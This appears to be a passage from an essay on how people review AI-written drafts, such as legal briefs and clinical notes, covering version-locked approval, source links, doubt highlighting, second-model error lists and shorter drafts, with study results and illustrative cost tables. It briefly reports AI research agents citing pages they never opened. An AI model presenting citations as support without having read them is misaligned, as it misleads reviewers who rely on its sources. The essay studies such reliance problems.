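A reviewer can check and correct a draft properly and still release the wrong version. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a case in Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal, a lawyer filed a petition full of false citations. He said he normally had AI do the research and write a first draft, then verified every citation himself. He said he had done so this time and removed the fake citations, but had accidentally made his final edits to the wrong version and filed the AI's original draft.

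The court did not decide whether this was true, but ruled that filing the wrong draft did not excuse the failure to verify the citations, and referred him to the Florida Bar. He promised to confirm in future that he was submitting the right version, but this remedy depends on him noticing the same kind of mistake.

Hopkins recommends tying approval to a specific version instead. Software can do this with a hash, a short code that is calculated from the whole file and changes if anyone alters even one character. When the reviewer signs, the software stores the code with the signature. Before the document goes out, the software calculates the code again and blocks the document if the two don't match. Any later change, even a harmless one, needs a new signature.

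In departments that keep their reports in another company's system, officers sign in Draft One and then copy the text into the police report, where they can still change it after signing. SB 524 more sensibly requires the signature on the final report.

In *JMOR*, the lawyer gave the court the version of the petition he said he had meant to file, but that version would have failed too. It left out the cases that defeated his argument, although Florida courts had settled the point by 1979. He could have verified every citation in it without discovering those cases.

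## Making errors easier to find

A lawyer who faces a large fine for false citations still has to look up every case in the brief. An organisation can instead make checking easier. Forcing questions make reviewers put in more effort, and an "early draft" label encourages criticism but doesn't show reviewers where to look. Software could do that by linking sentences to their sources, highlighting doubtful passages or listing possible errors. It could also write shorter drafts, so that there is less to check.

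The best argument for making errors easier to find comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues, who ran the maze experiments. They argue that people compare the effort of doing a task themselves, accepting the AI's answer, and checking that answer, so an aid reduces overreliance if it makes checking take less effort than doing the task without help.

Checking an AI scribe's note can easily take longer than writing one. If a visit lasts 15 minutes and the clinician could write the note by hand in five, replaying the whole recording to check the AI's version takes three times as long as writing the note.

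### Links to the source

Source links let the reviewer click a sentence in the draft and see or hear the part of the source material it came from. A clinician who clicks "cetirizine" hears the patient say "Cetraben". If the AI invented a physical examination, the link will be missing or lead to something irrelevant.

Links do little for omissions, because if the draft leaves out an allergy, there is no sentence about it to click. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) calls choices that an interface hides in this way "devilishly hard to recover from". Software could instead mark the parts of the transcript that no sentence in the draft links to. The clinician would have to skim some small talk, but the marked parts would also include the allergy. *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (2024) similarly suggests changing how the original text looks so that people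 can skim it instead of relying on a summary.

Links also help only if people open them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from a simulated chatbot that was wrong half the time. Four of its answers came with links. People opened at least one link for 22% to 28% of those answers. 45 people opened at least one link for all four answers, while 189 never opened any.

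| | Correct final answers when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No links | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Links, but the person opened none | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| The person opened at least one link | 81.7% | 37.0% |

People chose whether to click, so the last row may partly reflect that more careful people were more likely to click. The questions were deliberately hard. People who opened a link still got 63% of the answers wrong when the AI was wrong, although the linked pages were mostly accurate.

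Checking seems to be partly a habit. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants could look up six answers in sources outside the chatbot. The two most common choices were to look up all six (82 people) or none (63 people).

Links can increase people's trust in an answer even if they never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted its answers. Links raised trust even when the researchers took them at random from other people's questions, though relevant links raised it more. Participants checked the links for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%).

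Making sources more visible does not necessarily get people to read them. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) compared four layouts in an essay-writing task with 394 people. When source details were always on screen, people moved the cursor over them about 25 times on average, versus four or five times in the other layouts. But people averaged less than one click each in every layout. In a small test reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students who were asked to judge whether chatbots' answers were accurate clicked on at most about 12% of the references.

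People do open sources when it takes very little effort. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to rely on an AI's verdicts about eight claims. Two documents with the evidence were in the same window, one click away. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. The study had no comparison group with ordinary links, and participants' only task was to judge the AI, so the layout may not fully explain why they opened sources more often than people in other studies. Participants still accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts.

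Explanations of the AI's verdict made people less likely to look at the evidence. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. Showing people the right passage may work better than explaining the verdict. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people successfully verified 94% of claims when the software put the most useful evidence first, but 74% when it only selected a set of relevant sentences. They also read an average of 2.5 sentences when the evidence was ranked, instead of 3.9.

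In a business report based on web research, the AI may also not have read the pages it links to. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 opened only 0.2% to 2.3% of the pages it cited and relied on search results for the rest. Completely invented links are now rare, at 1% to 2% of citations in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026). A working link is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the sentence. Similarly, most of the cases in the *Capital Standard* briefs were real but did not support the argument.

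### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting directs the reviewer to the passages that the software considers most likely to be wrong. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, describe several ways to calculate how doubtful a passage is:

- The software asks the model how confident it is.
- It looks at the probabilities the model gave to each possible word. If "25 mg" had a probability of 55% and "75 mg" had 40%, the dose is doubtful. But the model may also hesitate between "began" and "started", which mean the same thing.
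- It has the model write several versions and looks for disagreements between them.

Software can also compare each sentence with the source material. All of these methods can miss an error from an earlier step. If speech recognition turned "Cetraben" into "cetirizine", the model may write "cetirizine" with high confidence in every version, and the word will match the transcript.

*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which highlights helped people answer factual questions. Twelve people read AI answers about fictional companies and took quizzes on the facts, with the source documents available. They got 78% of the questions right without highlights, 84% with them, and 88% when different colours showed whether a sentence contradicted the source or merely lacked support. Adding written explanations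 brought no further gain (87%), although participants tended to rank that version as the most useful. The experiment did not measure how many errors participants caught.

The highlights in this experiment were unusually accurate. They marked all 104 sentences that had a problem and only 19 of the 501 that didn't. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a larger test of automatic detection, the software at least partly marked 74.9% of the passages that people had labelled as unsupported. An AI model classified most of the misses as mistakes in the human labels, so the true rate may be closer to 90%.

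Wrong highlights could make people less accurate. In a follow-up, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels on half of the answers. People got 79% of the questions right when the labels were reversed, compared with 90% when they weren't. The two sets had different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

Highlights may also fail to save time. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations, some with highlights and some without. No type of highlighting made them consistently faster. Those who had used highlights later worked without them. Two thirds of this group had been slower with highlights on biomedical texts, but two thirds had been faster with them on social media posts.

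### What happens to the text without highlights

The main danger is that reviewers read the highlighted passages and skim everything else. The effect depends on how many errors the software highlights:

detection rate = share highlighted × detection rate for highlighted errors + share not highlighted × detection rate for the rest

| Errors highlighted | Reviewers catch, if highlighted | Reviewers catch, if not | Overall detection rate |
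|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 90% | 60% | 82.5% |
| 75% | 90% | 20% | 72.5% |
| 40% | 90% | 20% | 48% |

These figures are invented, but the last row is plausible for clinical notes. Omissions made up at least 54% of the errors in the three audits that Fox and colleagues cite, and software cannot highlight missing text, so it could highlight at most 46% of the errors.

Experiments on AI drafts do not seem to have reported separate detection rates for highlighted and unhighlighted errors. The closest evidence is the eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, in which breast-screening readers found fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they had its prompts than when they worked alone. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) reports something similar with code. Programmers often dealt with the highlighted errors but submitted their code without fixing an omission.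 The paper suggests margin notes where something is likely to be missing.

Some people may take a lack of warnings as proof that the software has checked the text. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about labels that showed how confident the AI was. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

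*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes software used in a Portuguese government programme to compare claims for home improvements with the applicants' invoices. The software marks each item "Manual Check" or "No Verification Needed". In a test on 200 applications, reviewers could skip about 76% of the checks. In actual use, their productivity rose by about 20%.

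The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, which Marques and colleagues take as a sign of fewer mistakes. But an applicant who receives too much money is unlikely to appeal, so the appeal rate would not reflect wrongly approved claims.

In another programme, the same team's software summarised companies' applications for reviewers. The similarity between the reviewers' summaries and the AI's averaged 0.77 before reviewers had the tool and 0.99 once they had it, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. The team considers this an improvement in consistency, but reviewers who copied the AI's text without checking it would produce the same result.

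### A second model that lists possible errors

A second AI model can read the draft and list possible errors for the reviewer, such as "The dose in the note is 75 mg, but the clinician said 25 mg." Unlike highlights, this list can include omissions.

An early example was OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), a version of GPT-4 that wrote critiques of code from ChatGPT. To train it, people inserted bugs into code and then described the bugs as if they had just found them. CriticGPT reported some bugs that did not exist.

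*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested error detection on 973 mostly Chinese financial documents with 4,123 known errors. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, found more of the errors than people did, but most of its reports were false alarms.

| Type of error | Found by GPT-4o | GPT-4o's reports that were right | Found by people | People's reports that were right |
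|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, such as an impossible date | 78.8% | 39.2% | 60.6% | 83.3% |
| Financial, such as a misused term | 52.4% | 43.2% | 44.7% | 85.0% |
| Reasoning, such as figures that conflict | 57.4% | 28.4% | 44.0% | 84.6% |

A report counted as right only if it also named the correct type of error. For reasoning errors, a reviewer would have to check about seven reports to find two real errors. In Portugal, some reviewers lost confidence in the software after errors that were typically minor or false alerts. Newer models should raise fewer false alerts, but the test did not examine what reviewers do with a list of reported errors.

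The number of errors an AI reviewer finds depends on its instructions as well as the model. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) planted 145 errors in 55 research papers and had two models review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when also told to compare the abstract with the results and the text with the figures. Both were older open models, so these rates are weak evidence of what today's best models can do. Similarly, software developers in *Less is More* found far more security flaws when told to look for them.

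### When both models miss the same error

A second model can catch errors that the first one misses, unless both miss the same kind. When Alharbi gave the models only the text of the papers and the ordinary instructions, Pixtral-Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims and Qwen2.5-VL found 28%. Neither found a single reversed trend, such as a statement that accuracy fell when the paper's tables showed that it rose, so running both models would not have helped with those errors.

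This shared blind spot is especially likely when the same model writes and checks the draft, or when both models use the same faulty transcript. In the earlier example, reviewers alone catch 60% of the 50 faulty drafts and release the other 20. Suppose a second model lists the error in 60% of the faulty drafts, and reviewers fix everything on its list.

| | Errors listed | Errors not listed | Reviewers catch, if not listed | Faulty drafts released |
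|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second model | 0 | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| Second model, no shared blind spot | 30 | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| Shared blind spot hides 20 errors | 18 | 32 | 60% | 13 |
| The same, and reviewers relax | 18 | 32 | 30% | 22 |

In the last row, reviewers trust the list and check the rest half as well, so they release more faulty drafts than they would without a second model. A different model may reduce the overlap, but it would still miss an error in the transcript. Giving it the audio recording would at least let it find speech recognition errors.

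### Shorter drafts

A shorter draft contains fewer statements to check and takes less time to compare with the source material. It may also need less editing. Dartmouth announced that editing a reply to a patient may take longer than writing it, but the team did not time anyone. They plan to measure editing time in future work.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the announcement, estimated how much editing each draft would need. The team used most of the 146,000 conversations to train models and ran its tests on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. For each message, software compared an AI draft with a clinician's own reply. It counted anything found only in the reply as text the clinician would have to add, and anything found only in the draft as text to delete.

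On the set of 100, the best commercial model's drafts contained 43% of what the clinicians wrote, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26%. Using another clinician's reply as the draft would reduce it by 24%. Much of the editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians rather than errors by the AI.

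The drafts were often long because they included things clinicians left out. Without special training or instructions, 89% of the models' replies included a medical assessment, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. The models' replies proposed a treatment or test 82% of the time, compared with 19% for clinicians, but included questions about symptoms only 2% of the time, compared with 36% for clinicians.

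Cutting text is not enough, as one of Dartmouth's examples shows. A 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, and the physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A shorter draft would have been quicker to read but would still have lacked the question.

Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, guesses that a draft brings a substantial benefit only if clinicians need to edit less than 30% of it. He says physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, but a draft that needs 75% of its text changed may take longer than writing from scratch. These are estimates from experience, not results of the study.

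Some evidence suggests that AI models have more trouble finding errors in longer documents. In He and colleagues' test, a score based on both errors found and false alarms fell from 40% to 17% as documents grew from about 2,500 to 50,000 words. People may have the same difficulty, but a clinical note is far shorter than any of those documents. Shortening a note could also do harm if the AI leaves out an allergy.

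### How cheap a check has to be

The argument by Vasconcelos and colleagues can be tested with rough figures. Suppose the note from the 15-minute visit contains 20 statements, and comparing one with the right part of the recording takes ten seconds. As in the earlier example, 5% of drafts are faulty, and a missed error costs the reviewer 60 minutes and the organisation 600. A check then pays if

detection rate > time spent checking ÷ (0.05 × loss from a missed error)

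| What the reviewer checks | Time | Detection rate needed to save the reviewer time | To save the organisation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole recording | 15 minutes | Impossible | 50% |
| All 20 statements, using links | 3 minutes 20 seconds | Impossible | 11% |
| A shorter draft with 8 statements, using links | 1 minute 20 seconds | 44% | 4% |
| A list of 5 possible errors | 50 seconds | 28% | 3% |
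| 4 highlighted statements | 40 seconds | 22% | 2% |

All four designs make checking faster than writing the note by hand, which takes five minutes. But a reviewer can approve the draft in a second, and checking all 20 links would take them more time than it saved them, even if they caught every error. This may be why so few people open links. Making checking faster than writing is therefore not enough to get reviewers to check when they bear little of the loss from errors.

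Links and highlights do not make omissions quicker to find, so a clinician who doesn't remember the visit well still needs to spend 15 minutes checking the recording. A list of possible omissions from a second model could reduce that time, but even the more sensitive method that Fox and colleagues tested missed most of the notes with omissions.

Clinics could reduce the time clinicians spend checking links by limiting the links to statements where an error would do the most harm. If four of the 20 statements concern drugs, doses or allergies, checking those takes 40 seconds. The software could also display the matching line of the transcript beside each of these statements, so that the clinician would not have to click.
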